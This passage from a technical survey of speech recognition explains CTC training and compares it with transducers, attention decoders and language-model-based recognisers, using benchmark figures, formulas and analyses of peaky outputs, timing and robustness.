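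Graves and Jaitly's network got fewer than 10% of characters wrong on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. If 10% of characters were wrong and the errors were independent, only 59% of five-letter words would be correct. The network's word error rate was competitive with hidden Markov systems only with a language model, which Graves and Jaitly added by using the network to rescore candidate transcripts from an older recogniser.

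Google's engineers kept speech sounds as labels for longer. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) reports that networks first trained with CTC and then tuned on whole sentences had matched the company's best models based on hidden Markov states. It also reports that using fewer frames per second made the models faster and more accurate.

### Deep Speech and the effect of more data

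In 2014, Baidu published Deep Speech, the design that Carlini and Wagner later attacked. Its network had five layers, only one of them recurrent, and produced letters. It used no pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov model, but it relied on a separate language model with a 495,000-word vocabulary.

Deep Speech's results on telephone conversations depended heavily on the amount of training data. With 300 hours of transcribed calls, it had a word error rate of 25.9%, compared with 18.4% for the best published hybrid. With 2,300 hours, a combination of four Deep Speech networks reached 16.0%, compared with 19.9% for a hybrid trained on 2,000 hours.

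Baidu also made its training data noisier. It mixed background noise into recordings and played loud noise through headphones to people while recording them, because people change their voices when they talk over noise. In a comparison of two networks trained on the same 5,000 hours, adding noise reduced the WER on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6%. The full system, trained on more than 7,000 hours, had a WER of 19.1% on 82 noisy recordings, compared with 30.5% for the best of four commercial services. Baidu recorded this small test set itself.

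*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) extended this approach to networks of up to 11 layers, trained on 11,940 hours of English speech. Some earlier CTC recognisers that output speech sounds had needed initial training on forced alignments from a hidden Markov system. Deep Speech 2 was trained from scratch, which removed this last use of hidden Markov systems in training.

Amodei and colleagues found that the WER on their ordinary development recordings fell from 29.23% when they trained on 120 hours of speech to 8.46% when they used the full collection. Each tenfold increase in data removed about 40% of the errors. Training one model would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics processor. They cut this to three to five days by spreading the work over 8 or 16 processors and writing a fast version of the CTC calculation for them.

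To save computation, the network kept only every third time step. This left too few time steps for some English transcripts, so Amodei and colleagues used pairs of letters as labels instead of single letters.

They also paid crowd workers to transcribe the test recordings, took the better of two attempts for each one, and compared the result with Deep Speech 2:

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Crowd workers |
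|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences, 1992 test | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| LibriSpeech, cleaner | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| Speech in real noisy places | 21.79% | 11.84% |

The network matched human transcribers on clean read speech but made almost twice as many errors as they did on noisy speech. The transcribers spent about 27 seconds on a clip of about five seconds, and they weren't necessarily skilled at the work. Later systems make far fewer errors than this network did.

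The same design worked for Mandarin, with Chinese characters as labels. On 100 short voice queries, its error rate was 3.7%, compared with 4.0% for a group of five people working together. The research version read each recording in both directions, so it could not begin until the speaker had finished. The deployed version read only forwards and had a character error rate of 6.10%, compared with 5.81% for the research version. With ten people speaking to the server at once, it typically returned a transcript 44 milliseconds after the end of the recording.

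### Learning from untranscribed speech

All these recognisers needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech to work well, and few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have that much. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) moved most of the learning to recordings without transcripts, an approach called self-supervised pretraining.

Their encoder has two parts. First, seven layers of learned filters turn raw audio samples into one vector for about every 20 milliseconds of sound, replacing the usual frequency summaries. A Transformer network then computes a new vector for each position, using information from every position in the recording.

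During pretraining, the software hides about half of the vectors from the Transformer, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden position, the Transformer must pick out what belongs there from 101 candidates. One is correct, and the other 100 come from other hidden positions in the same recording. The candidates are simplified versions of the vectors, which the encoder builds by choosing one entry from each of two learned lists of 320, so there are at most 102,400 of them. If $c_t$ is the Transformer's output at position $t$ and $q_t$ the correct candidate, the loss is

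$$L_m = -\ln \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(c_t,\, q_t)/\kappa}}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} e^{\,\text{sim}(c_t,\, \tilde{q})/\kappa}}$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. A network that could not tell them apart would have a loss of ln 101, or about 4.6. An extra term in the loss encourages the encoder to use all the entries in its lists, since the task would be of little use if most candidates looked the same.

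Baevski and colleagues used CTC only afterwards. They added a single layer with random weights and character outputs on top of the Transformer, then trained with the CTC loss on transcribed speech. For the first 10,000 steps they adjusted only the new layer, and after that they adjusted the Transformer as well.

The larger model pretrained on 53,200 hours of audiobooks. These are its error rates on LibriSpeech with different amounts of transcribed speech:

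| Transcribed speech | Cleaner recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |

With ten minutes of transcribed speech, just 48 recordings, wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors on LibriSpeech than Deep Speech 2 had with almost 12,000 hours. This was partly because a strong language model, trained on a large amount of text, helped the CTC network with decoding. A smaller wav2vec 2.0 model trained on the same ten minutes had a WER of 6.9% on the cleaner recordings with that language model and 9.1% with a simpler one. Pretraining helped less when transcripts were plentiful. With all 960 hours transcribed, the same large network without any pretraining had a WER of 2.1% on the cleaner recordings and 4.6% on the harder ones.

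Many later recognisers start from a few publicly available pretrained encoders, which may also affect whether an attack on one recogniser works on another.

### Transducers

By 2020 CTC had several rivals. The oldest was the transducer, which Graves himself introduced in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). It has neither CTC's limit on transcript length nor its assumption that the labels in different frames are independent.

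Treating frames as independent can force a network to give probability to wrong spellings. Suppose it has to output the end of "theatre" in two frames, and its training transcripts contain the British "re" and the American "er" equally often. The best it can do without favouring one spelling is to give *r* and *e* a probability of 0.5 each in both frames. Each correct ending then has a probability of only 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 goes to "rr" and "ee", which CTC merges into a single letter. A model that conditions on its previous output could give each spelling 0.5, because it would always output *e* after *r* and *r* after *e*.

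*Exploring Pre-training with Alignments for RNN Transducer based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) describes the transducer's three parts. An encoder computes a vector for each frame, as in CTC. A prediction network computes a vector from the labels already in the transcript. A joint network combines the two vectors and gives a probability for each possible next label, including the blank.

In a transducer, a blank moves the model to the next frame, while any other label extends the transcript without changing the frame, so the model can output several labels in one frame. Repeated labels do not merge as they do in CTC, so the two *n*'s of "dinner" need no blank between them.

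Training still adds up all alignments. Let $\alpha(t,u)$ be the total probability of reaching frame $t$ with $u$ labels written, and let $P(k \mid t,u)$ be the probability of label $k$ at that point. Either the transducer has just moved on from the previous frame or it has just written a label:

$$\alpha(t,u) = \alpha(t-1,u)\,P(\varnothing \mid t-1,u) + \alpha(t,u-1)\,P(y_u \mid t,u-1)$$

The transducer requires more computation than CTC because its probabilities depend on the position in the transcript as well as on the frame. For five seconds of conversation with 250 frames, 120 characters and 29 labels, CTC requires 7,250 probabilities and a straightforward transducer requires 877,250. Like CTC, the transducer goes through the audio in order, so with a suitable encoder it can transcribe speech as it arrives. A newer version, the token-and-duration transducer, also predicts how long each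 label lasts and can use that duration to skip frames.

### Attention decoders

An attention decoder gives up the sum over alignments altogether. It writes the transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the audio and on everything written so far:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{u=1}^{U} P(y_u \mid y_1, \dots, y_{u-1}, x)$$

Before writing each token, the decoder computes a weight for every frame and takes the weighted average of the encoder's vectors. To write the *d* in "dinner", it should put most of the weight on the frames where the speaker said *d*. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) describes a version in which the weights also depend on those used for the previous token.

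Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, tested such a recogniser on part of Google's voice search task. It had a WER of 14.1% without a dictionary or language model, and 10.3% when a language model reranked its best 32 candidates. Google's best hidden Markov system did better, at 8.0%.

CTC allows only alignments that move forward through the audio, but the attention formula has no such constraint. An attention decoder can return to frames it has already transcribed and repeat a phrase, or jump ahead and leave words out. *A comparable study of modeling units for end-to-end Mandarin speech recognition* (2018) describes one remedy, an extra term in the search that rewards transcripts whose attention covers all the frames, with no added reward for covering a frame twice.

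OpenAI's Whisper is the best-known recogniser with an attention decoder. It processes audio in 30-second windows, and its large versions cover 99 languages. Its decoder must run once for every token, which makes it slower than a CTC head.

### Training with both losses

A recogniser can also have a CTC head and an attention decoder on the same encoder. Training then minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

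$$L = \lambda L_{\text{CTC}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{att}}$$

Here $L_{\text{att}}$ is the negative logarithm of the attention decoder's probability for the correct transcript, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a CTC loss of 2 and an attention loss of 1 give a total of 1.3. The encoder receives gradients from both losses. After training, developers can combine the CTC and attention scores when they search for the best transcript, or discard the CTC head.

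Combining CTC with attention is usually thought to help because CTC pushes the encoder, and through it the attention, towards alignments that run in order. Kürzinger (2024), in *Exploring Hybrid CTC/Attention End-to-End Speech Recognition*, examined this idea with 70 models and 590 decoding runs on recorded TED talks. Models trained with both losses were more accurate than those with CTC or attention alone. This is good evidence that the combination helps, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because two decoders that make different mistakes could also correct each other during the search.

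### Language models that take in speech

The newest alternative to CTC attaches a speech encoder to a large language model. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (Saon, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in IBM's Granite Speech. An encoder with 440 million parameters turns the audio into vectors. A small network called an adapter shortens the sequence to about ten vectors a second and converts them into a form that the language model can process like words. The language model, which has a billion parameters in the smallest version, then writes the transcript one token at a time.

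As with an attention decoder, training does not explicitly sum over alignments. The advantage is that the language model has already learned from a huge amount of text which words are likely to follow others. The model can also make the transcript more fluent than the speech was.

IBM nevertheless trained the encoder with CTC to predict characters, then froze it before connecting it to the language model. When Saon and colleagues wrote, the five most accurate open models on a widely used leaderboard all combined a speech encoder with a language model. Some of those encoders had been trained with CTC, and others with the transducer loss or as part of an attention recogniser.

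### How common CTC was in 2026

That leaderboard helps show whether CTC is still the standard. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, ran 86 recognisers under the same conditions and updated their figures on 27 March 2026. Among the open models, they counted 32 with Transformer decoders (a type of attention decoder), 26 with CTC, 12 with language models and 8 with transducers. Models with two kinds of decoder count twice.

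CTC came second by number of entries, but 14 of its 26 entries belong to one family, models with self-supervised encoders such as wav2vec 2.0. Only one entry with such an encoder uses a method other than CTC. The count is also weak evidence of how widely CTC is used, because an old research model counts as much as one that serves millions of people.

By accuracy, CTC did considerably worse. The best CTC model ranked 34th on short English recordings, counting commercial systems. These are some of the results, averaged over eight test sets, with speed as the number of hours of audio transcribed per hour of computing:

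| Model | Decoder | WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | CTC | 8.96% | 6,400 |

Parakeet CTC would transcribe 100 hours of recordings in just over two minutes, compared with about 11 minutes for the Cohere model, but it would make 37% more errors. It is as accurate as Whisper and almost 19 times as fast, but it only covers English.

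The transducer is the stronger competitor to CTC. Parakeet TDT was both more accurate and faster than Parakeet CTC on these short recordings. But Parakeet TDT is also a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that transducers are inherently faster, and the fastest model in the table uses CTC. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, Parakeet CTC was faster than the third version of Parakeet TDT, at 2,790 times real time compared with 1,000, but less accurate, with a WER of 12.9% compared with 10.7%.

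Differences in training data and encoders affect all these figures, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the decoder. Still, CTC was not the standard method of speech recognition by March 2026. It was common where speed mattered more than the last few percentage points of accuracy, and it was the usual way to turn a self-supervised encoder into a recogniser.

### Languages with little transcribed speech

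Meta's Omnilingual ASR shows why CTC and self-supervised encoders are used together. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) scaled wav2vec 2.0 to 7 billion parameters and built recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. The transcribed data they released for more than 300 languages averages only about ten hours per language, so the encoder has to learn about speech mostly from untranscribed recordings.

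They released two families of recognisers built on these encoders. One adds a CTC head, which Keren and colleagues recommend for basic uses, and the other adds a decoder modelled on large language models, for the highest accuracy. Srivastav and colleagues tested the largest version of each on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The CTC version had an average WER of 5.84% and ran at 155 times real time, while the other had 4.39% and ran at 21 times. CTC was about seven times as fast and made a third more errors. Because the two share the same kind of encoder, this comparison is a better guide to the accuracy lost with CTC than the English rankings. The trade-off was smaller in the matched pair that Yang and colleagues trained from language models.

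Those five European languages have plenty of transcribed speech, so the comparison may not hold for the languages that Omnilingual ASR was mainly built to serve. The decoder has another advantage for these languages, because a special version can transcribe a language it was not trained on if given a few transcribed recordings as examples. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that this is less accurate than using a fully trained system. Adding a language to an ordinary CTC recogniser means training it again, which requires expertise and computing power that many communities lack.

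### A CTC draft for a language model to check

The encoder in Granite Speech keeps its CTC head after training. Saon and colleagues use this head to produce a draft transcript by greedy decoding, and the slow language model then runs only as much as the draft requires.

The procedure begins by measuring how uncertain the CTC head was in each frame. The measure is the entropy of the label probabilities:

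$$H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k) \ln p_t(k)$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. If every frame's entropy is below a threshold, the recogniser accepts the draft without running the language model. If even one frame is above it, the whole draft goes to the language model. In the high-accuracy setting the threshold is 0.7, just above the entropy of two equally probable labels, 0.693.

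The language model then checks the draft in a single run, because the tokens are already there and the model can compute all their probabilities in parallel. Writing a transcript takes one run per token. The model accepts the draft if every token has a probability above 0.2, even if some tokens are not its first choice.

If some token fails, the recogniser keeps the draft up to that point, and the language model writes the rest in the usual way.

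Saon and colleagues compared three ways of running the smallest Granite model on eight English test sets. The speeds are again multiples of real time, but on a faster processor than the leaderboard's:

| Method | Average WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes everything | 5.75% | 564 |
| CTC draft, strict thresholds | 5.58% | 548 |
| CTC draft, loose thresholds | 6.56% | 2,491 |

With strict thresholds, the entropy test accepted 14% of drafts on average and the language model's check 47%. The improvement in accuracy is small but statistically significant. It is surprising because the drafts come from the weaker system. Saon and colleagues think that the CTC head and the language model make different kinds of mistakes. In one recording from the European Parliament, the speaker said "business is demanding". The CTC head transcribed this correctly, but the language model on its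 own produced "businesses are". When the model only had to check whether the draft was plausible, it accepted the correct wording.

Tests with parts of the procedure removed support this explanation. When every draft that failed the entropy test went straight to full rewriting, without the language model's check, the lowest WER was 5.75%, no better than using the language model alone. Without the entropy test, accuracy stayed about the same but the fastest settings became much slower.

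The loose thresholds are 3.0 for entropy and 0.1 for token probability. An entropy of 3.0 corresponds to about 20 equally probable labels, so nearly every draft passes and the system is close to a plain CTC recogniser. With these thresholds, it ran 4.4 times as fast as the language model alone. Saon and colleagues report 12% more errors, though their averages rise from 5.75% to 6.56%, an increase of 14%. The increase was much larger on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers in several languages, where the WER rose from 5.06% to 7.11%. On Portuguese audiobooks, the system was more accurate than the language model alone, with a WER of 8.83% against 10.25%.

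The strict setting did not always save time either. On company earnings calls, speed fell from 391 to 278 times real time because few drafts passed, so the recogniser had to check the drafts and then produce most of the transcripts as well. The method works only for transcription, not for tasks such as translation, and only if the encoder was trained with CTC and stayed frozen while the language model was trained.

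## How does CTC training shape a recogniser's behaviour?

CTC assumes that the labels in different frames are independent given the audio. This conditional independence assumption affects which mistakes a CTC recogniser makes, while the sum over alignments affects how confident its outputs are and when they appear.

### What independence costs and what it spares

Independence can make a network give probability to wrong spellings, as with the two endings of "theatre". Homophones such as "their" and "there" cause similar trouble, although the neighbouring words usually show which is right. A CTC encoder processes the whole recording and can learn to use those words, but only from transcribed speech, which is much scarcer than text. This is one reason CTC recognisers benefit from a separate language model.

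A CTC model can be almost as accurate as an attention model. In *OWSM-CTC*, Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2024) trained a CTC model with about a billion parameters on 180,000 hours of speech in 151 languages, and compared it with an attention model of the same size trained on the same data. The CTC model had an average WER of 7.9% on nine English test sets, against 7.7% for the attention model, and was 3.6 times as fast. In other languages its average error rate was 16.2%, against 15.2% for the attention model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes makes spelling and grammar mistakes, which they attribute to the lack of a language model.

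OWSM-CTC would probably have performed worse with plain CTC. Four of its 27 encoder layers compute provisional label probabilities and pass them to the layers above. Those later layers can therefore use the early guesses for other frames, which partly compensates for CTC's assumption that the labels at different frames are independent given the audio.

CTC predicts each frame's label independently given the audio, so a wrong label doesn't cause further errors. If the recogniser picks the wrong label in frame 40, the probabilities in frame 41 stay the same. In an attention decoder, each token is an input for the next ones, so one mistake can lead to others. A change in the audio at frame 40 can still alter a CTC recogniser's probabilities in distant frames, because the encoder mixes information from many frames.

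### Why the blank takes over

Zeyer and colleagues traced peaky behaviour to the number of blanks in the possible alignments. Their simplest case has a single label, *a*, and a blank. If the correct transcript is "a" and the recording has five frames, an alignment is an unbroken run of *a*'s with blanks on either side. There are 15 of these:

| Length of the run | Alignments | Total blanks | Total *a*'s |
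|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 15 | 40 | 35 |

An untrained network gives both labels a probability of 0.5, which makes all 15 alignments equally probable. The soft alignment gives the blank an average share of 40/75, or 0.533, which is more than 0.5, so the first training step raises the blank's score whatever the audio sounds like.

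The effect reinforces itself, because as the blank becomes more probable, alignments with many blanks gain a larger share of the total probability, which raises the blank's probability further. Zeyer and colleagues simulated this in a network with only a bias, which ignores the audio and outputs the same two probabilities in every frame. The network settles at about 0.72 for the blank and 0.28 for *a*. Training has then reduced the loss, raising the probability of the correct transcript from 0.47 to 0.54. But the blank is now the most probable label in every frame, so greedy decoding outputs nothing.

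Real recognisers do use the audio, but their output layers usually also include a bias, which training pushes towards the blank in the same way. The push is stronger in longer recordings. With one label and 24 frames, the blank is more common than the label in 18 of the frames.

A network that does use the audio can fail in the same way. Zeyer and colleagues constructed a task with two kinds of frame, one for the sound of *a* and one for its absence. The *a* frames fill the middle half of the recording, and the correct transcript is again "a". A simple feed-forward network that sees one frame at a time could solve the task perfectly by outputting *a* for the first kind of frame and blank for the second. However, Zeyer and colleagues proved that with 16 or more frames and equal starting probabilities, gradient descent leads to a network that always outputs blank and so has an error rate of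 100%.

With 16 frames, the first training step already goes wrong by making the blank more probable in the frames with the sound as well as those without it. This happens because the soft alignment gives the blank an average share of 0.507 in the frames with the sound and 0.743 in the others. Once the blank is more probable than *a*, the most probable correct alignments contain a single *a*, but this network cannot output *a* in just one of eight identical frames.

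The theorem covers only this artificial task and a very weak network. Most encoders combine information from many frames, so they can single out one frame for a spike. Zeyer and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on a similar task with three labels, and it learned to produce the correct transcript at every input length they tried. Its outputs were not peaky with up to 20 frames, but with more frames they tended to become peaky and the network took longer to learn.

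The blank also makes the spikes less harmful, because it can occur inside a word and so lets each spike stay close to its sound. Hidden Markov systems usually have a silence label instead, which can occur only between words. With that label, peaky training would squeeze the three sounds of "ping" into three neighbouring frames.

### Confidence scores

In *CR-CTC*, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how peaky an ordinary CTC recogniser becomes. Their recogniser had 64 million parameters, used 500 word pieces as labels and ran at 25 frames a second. On the LibriSpeech test recordings, each word piece lasted 1.04 frames on average. The average probability along the best alignment was 99.64% for blanks and 98.50% for word pieces, although the recogniser got 6.02% of words wrong on the harder recordings.

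Such probabilities make poor confidence scores, especially when software averages them over all frames. Five seconds of speech have 125 frames at this rate, so if the probability of one word piece fell from 0.985 to 0.5, the average would drop by only 0.004. Leaving out the blanks makes the drop easier to see, but the score then cannot reflect a word that the recogniser missed altogether. Overconfidence also makes entropy harder to use as a warning sign. It might make a recogniser easier to attack too, but only experiments with attacks can settle that.

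### Timing

CTC recognisers are popular for forced alignment, although the CTC loss does not fix when each label occurs. The probability of an alignment is a product over frames, so software can quickly find the most probable alignment for a known transcript, as *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes.

CTC alignments tend to make words too short. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, tested MMS-300M, a CTC model widely used for alignment, on 11,025 words from TIMIT with hand-marked boundaries. In the median word, 67% of the frames were blank. The first letter appeared a median of 33 milliseconds after the word began, and the last letter ended 26 milliseconds before the word did.

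Zolkepli also compared several aligners on the same recordings:

| Aligner | Method | Average error | Boundaries within 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Forced Aligner | Hidden Markov model | 19.1 ms | 68.2% |
| MMS-300M, best settings | CTC | 29.2 ms | 45.5% |
| MMS-300M, worst settings | CTC | 46.8 ms | 31.0% |
| Whisper with stable-ts | Attention | 77.5 ms | 20.6% |

CTC's word boundaries were less precise than the hidden Markov aligner's but more precise than those from Whisper's attention weights. The two rows for MMS-300M use identical network outputs and differ only in how the software turns spikes into word boundaries. Simulated telephone sound affected CTC less than it affected the hidden Markov aligner. With one standard decoding method, MMS-300M's average error rose from 37.5 to 37.9 milliseconds, while the aligner's rose from 19.1 to 25.3.

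Errors of this size can impair other systems that rely on the alignments. In 32.3 million words of Malaysian speech aligned with MMS-300M, nearly every word boundary had a gap, and about half of the gaps lasted at least a tenth of a second. A speech detector found speech in the middle of 85% to 92% of these gaps. A system trained on these alignments to recognise when a speaker has finished would learn from false pauses.

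Some uses of CTC need only the order of the sounds and their rough positions. The speech synthesiser in *CTC-TTS* (2026), for example, uses CTC to match groups of sounds to stretches of audio. It assigns each blank to the sound that follows and does not depend on exact boundaries.

Training can also correct the timing. Zolkepli trained CTC recognisers on 47 hours of speech in which people had placed or corrected the boundaries. One of them, built on Whisper's encoder and also trained to classify each frame as inside or outside a word, had an average error of 16.2 milliseconds on TIMIT, lower than the hidden Markov aligner's. The imprecision therefore comes largely from the CTC loss not specifying when each label should occur.

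### Making the outputs less peaky

One remedy divides each label's probability by its average over the recording, known as a label prior:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\ln \sum_{\pi:\, B(\pi)=y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_t(\pi_t)}{\bar p(\pi_t)}, \qquad \bar p(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(k)$$

Suppose the blank has an average probability of 0.9 and *n* has 0.02. In a frame where the blank has 0.6 and *n* has 0.3, dividing by these averages gives ratios of 0.67 and 15, so the frame strongly favours *n*. For the network that ignores the audio, every ratio is 1 and the sum in the five-frame example is always 15, so outputting more blanks no longer reduces the loss.

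With this change, the feed-forward network that had ended at 100% error learned its task perfectly. Zeyer and colleagues warn that a badly estimated prior can let another label dominate, which happened in some of their experiments when they estimated the prior with a running average. On real speech, Yao and colleagues attribute more accurate forced alignment to label priors.

Another approach, entropy regularisation, changes the loss to favour more spread-out probabilities. Yao and colleagues tested a related penalty, SR-CTC, that encourages smoother outputs. Their main method, consistency regularisation (CR-CTC), reduces the peaks indirectly.

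CR-CTC makes two copies of each recording's frequency summary and blanks out different stretches of time and frequency bands in each. The same network processes both copies. Training minimises the average of their CTC losses plus a penalty for disagreement:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{CTC}}^{(a)} + L_{\text{CTC}}^{(b)}\right) + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[D\big(p_t^{(b)} \,\|\, p_t^{(a)}\big) + D\big(p_t^{(a)} \,\|\, p_t^{(b)}\big)\right]$$

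Here $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k) \ln \frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. During training, the first set in each $D$ is a fixed target for the second.

Suppose that in some frame the network gives *n* a probability of 0.99 for one copy and 0.01 for the other, and gives the blank the rest in each case. Half the bracket is then about 4.5. It would be zero if both copies had given *n* a probability of 0.5. Sharp spikes therefore incur a large penalty whenever masking moves or removes them, so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities.

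Yao and colleagues compared the three losses on LibriSpeech, using greedy decoding:

| Loss | WER, harder | WER, cleaner | Word piece probability | Blank probability | Frames per word piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 6.02% | 2.51% | 98.50% | 99.64% | 1.04 |
| SR-CTC | 5.22% | 2.32% | 90.04% | 95.44% | 4.25 |
| CR-CTC | 4.62% | 2.12% | 89.42% | 94.19% | 1.28 |

CR-CTC removed almost a quarter of the errors on the harder recordings. Since it processes every recording twice, Yao and colleagues halved the batch size and the number of passes through the data to keep the amount of training computation the same.

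Smoother outputs explain only part of the gain, because SR-CTC achieved little more than half of the improvement on the harder recordings. The rest probably comes from the masking, because the network has to predict the labels in masked stretches from the surrounding speech. When both copies had the same, lighter masking, the WER rose from 4.62% to 5.11%. Heavier masking without the consistency penalty made ordinary CTC worse, with a WER of 6.28%.

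These results also suggest that the independence assumption reduces accuracy less than the usual comparisons imply. CR-CTC still treats frames as independent, yet it nearly matched or slightly beat transducers with the same type of encoder. With the largest encoders tested on LibriSpeech, the WERs on the harder recordings were 5.72% for CTC, 4.35% for CR-CTC and 4.38% for the transducer. When Yao and colleagues added CR-CTC to the transducer's training, its WER fell to 3.95%, so its ability to use earlier labels still seems to help.

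Novosad found that CR-CTC also makes a recogniser's scores more reliable. In 15.7% of recordings, an ordinary CTC head tended to give higher probabilities to candidate transcripts with more errors. With CR-CTC, this happened in 6.9%. The difference may not be due to CR-CTC alone, because the ordinary recogniser's encoder had learned mainly from an attention loss.

Once the network's output and the soft alignment both put nearly all of a frame's probability on the blank, the gradient in that frame is almost zero, and only the frames near the spikes still contribute to training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DESign*, also observed this effect of peaky outputs in systems that recognise sign language from video. They added CTC losses to earlier parts of the network so that it would give weight to other alignments.

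### Noise and unfamiliar speech

Recognisers also differ in how they handle audio unlike their training data. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, tested four recognisers trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, using 39,323 clips of British conversation. The recordings came from portable tape recorders in the early 1990s and often had a lot of background noise. Each clip contained 5 to 15 words, so a transcript of 200 characters or more was almost certainly wrong.

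| Recogniser | Transcripts of 200 characters or more |
|---|---|
| Attention | 170 |
| Attention, trained with an extra CTC loss | 95 |
| CTC | 34 |
| Hidden Markov hybrid | 0 |

For one 13-second clip, the first attention model output "HU" repeatedly, and its attention weights kept returning to the same part of the audio. The second model, trained with an extra CTC loss, still had such failures, although it was the most accurate of the four on LibriSpeech.

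The CTC recogniser produced far fewer overlong transcripts, but it still produced 34. CTC allows at most one label per frame, which is a loose limit when the labels are letters, since ten seconds of audio at 50 frames a second allows up to 500 letters. This recogniser also used a language model in its search, so the CTC network may not be the only cause of these failures.

To fix the first attention model's overlong transcripts, Keung and colleagues trained a second network to predict the length of the transcript and cut off anything beyond 1.3 times that length. This brought all but 10 of the 170 overlong transcripts below 200 characters and did not change the WER on LibriSpeech.

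Peng and colleagues later compared much larger models, first on random noise lasting 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Whisper large-v3 output "Fjell", "Fusilet" and "Rekordverk", while their own attention model output "thank you" twice and then "(Applause)". OWSM-CTC output little except punctuation. Three inputs are not much evidence, and Keung and colleagues had seen no invented text when they gave their own models silence and white noise.

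The evidence on repetition is stronger. Peng and colleagues counted an output as a failure if it repeated a string of up to ten characters at least five times in a row. Among 286,000 outputs, the attention model had 2,448 failures with greedy decoding and 630 with beam search, while OWSM-CTC had three. The two models had the same size and training data. However, the task was speech translation, where words often have to change order, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary transcription.

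Recognisers built on language models also output one token at a time. Peng and colleagues expected them to have the same weakness but did not test any.

### Better transcripts among the candidates

A CTC recogniser often gives some probability to a better transcript than the one it outputs. The oracle gap measures this as the difference between the WER of the chosen transcripts and the WER from always picking the best candidate. In Novosad's tests, the gap was 1.58 percentage points with 16 candidates per recording and 2.49 with 128. No real system could close the whole gap, because finding the best candidate requires knowing the correct transcript.

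CTC scores become less useful for ranking candidates as the list of candidates grows. Novosad measured the rank correlation between each candidate's score and its WER, where −1 means a perfect ranking. For CTC scores, the correlation weakened from −0.574 with 4 candidates to −0.347 with 16 and −0.270 with 128. For scores from the language model RoBERTa, it weakened less, from −0.484 with 16 candidates to −0.461 with 128.

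Novosad did not simply pick the candidate that RoBERTa scored highest. The method treats each candidate $y'$ in turn as the possible truth and chooses the transcript with the lowest expected character error rate (CER):

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{y'} Q(y')\, \text{CER}(y, y')$$

The weights $Q(y')$ come from RoBERTa's scores, so a transcript that resembles many plausible candidates beats an unusual one with a slightly higher score. The method brought no significant gain on European Parliament speeches, where the recogniser's top-ranked transcript was already the best candidate in 91.5% of recordings. It also failed when the background noise was as strong as the speech, because there were too few good candidates.

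Further training did not close the gap. Novosad fine-tuned the recogniser to reduce its expected WER, the goal that Graves and Jaitly pursued in 2014. In four attempts, the WER on the harder recordings rose from 6.67% to between 12.85% and 15.57%. (The starting figure is higher than the 6.02% for greedy decoding in the other tests because the training software computed the frequency summaries slightly differently.) The training recordings left almost nothing to learn from, because the recogniser's first choices had a WER of 1.09% and the best candidates had one of 1.08%.

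### When the transcript itself is uncertain

CTC treats the training transcript as the only correct answer. The loss therefore pushes the network towards full confidence in one transcriber's choice, even where careful transcribers disagree, such as on spellings, vowel marks or word endings that a fast speaker barely pronounces.

Kumar, Mohanta and Ghosh (2026), in *A Training Criterion with Token-Level Tolerance to Transcription Ambiguity*, allow an alignment to replace any label in the transcript with a wildcard. The wildcard's probability in a frame is the average over all labels except the blank. Further wildcards can absorb sounds that the transcript leaves out. Each use carries a penalty:

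$$L = -\ln \sum_{\pi} \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t)\right) e^{\,n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2}$$

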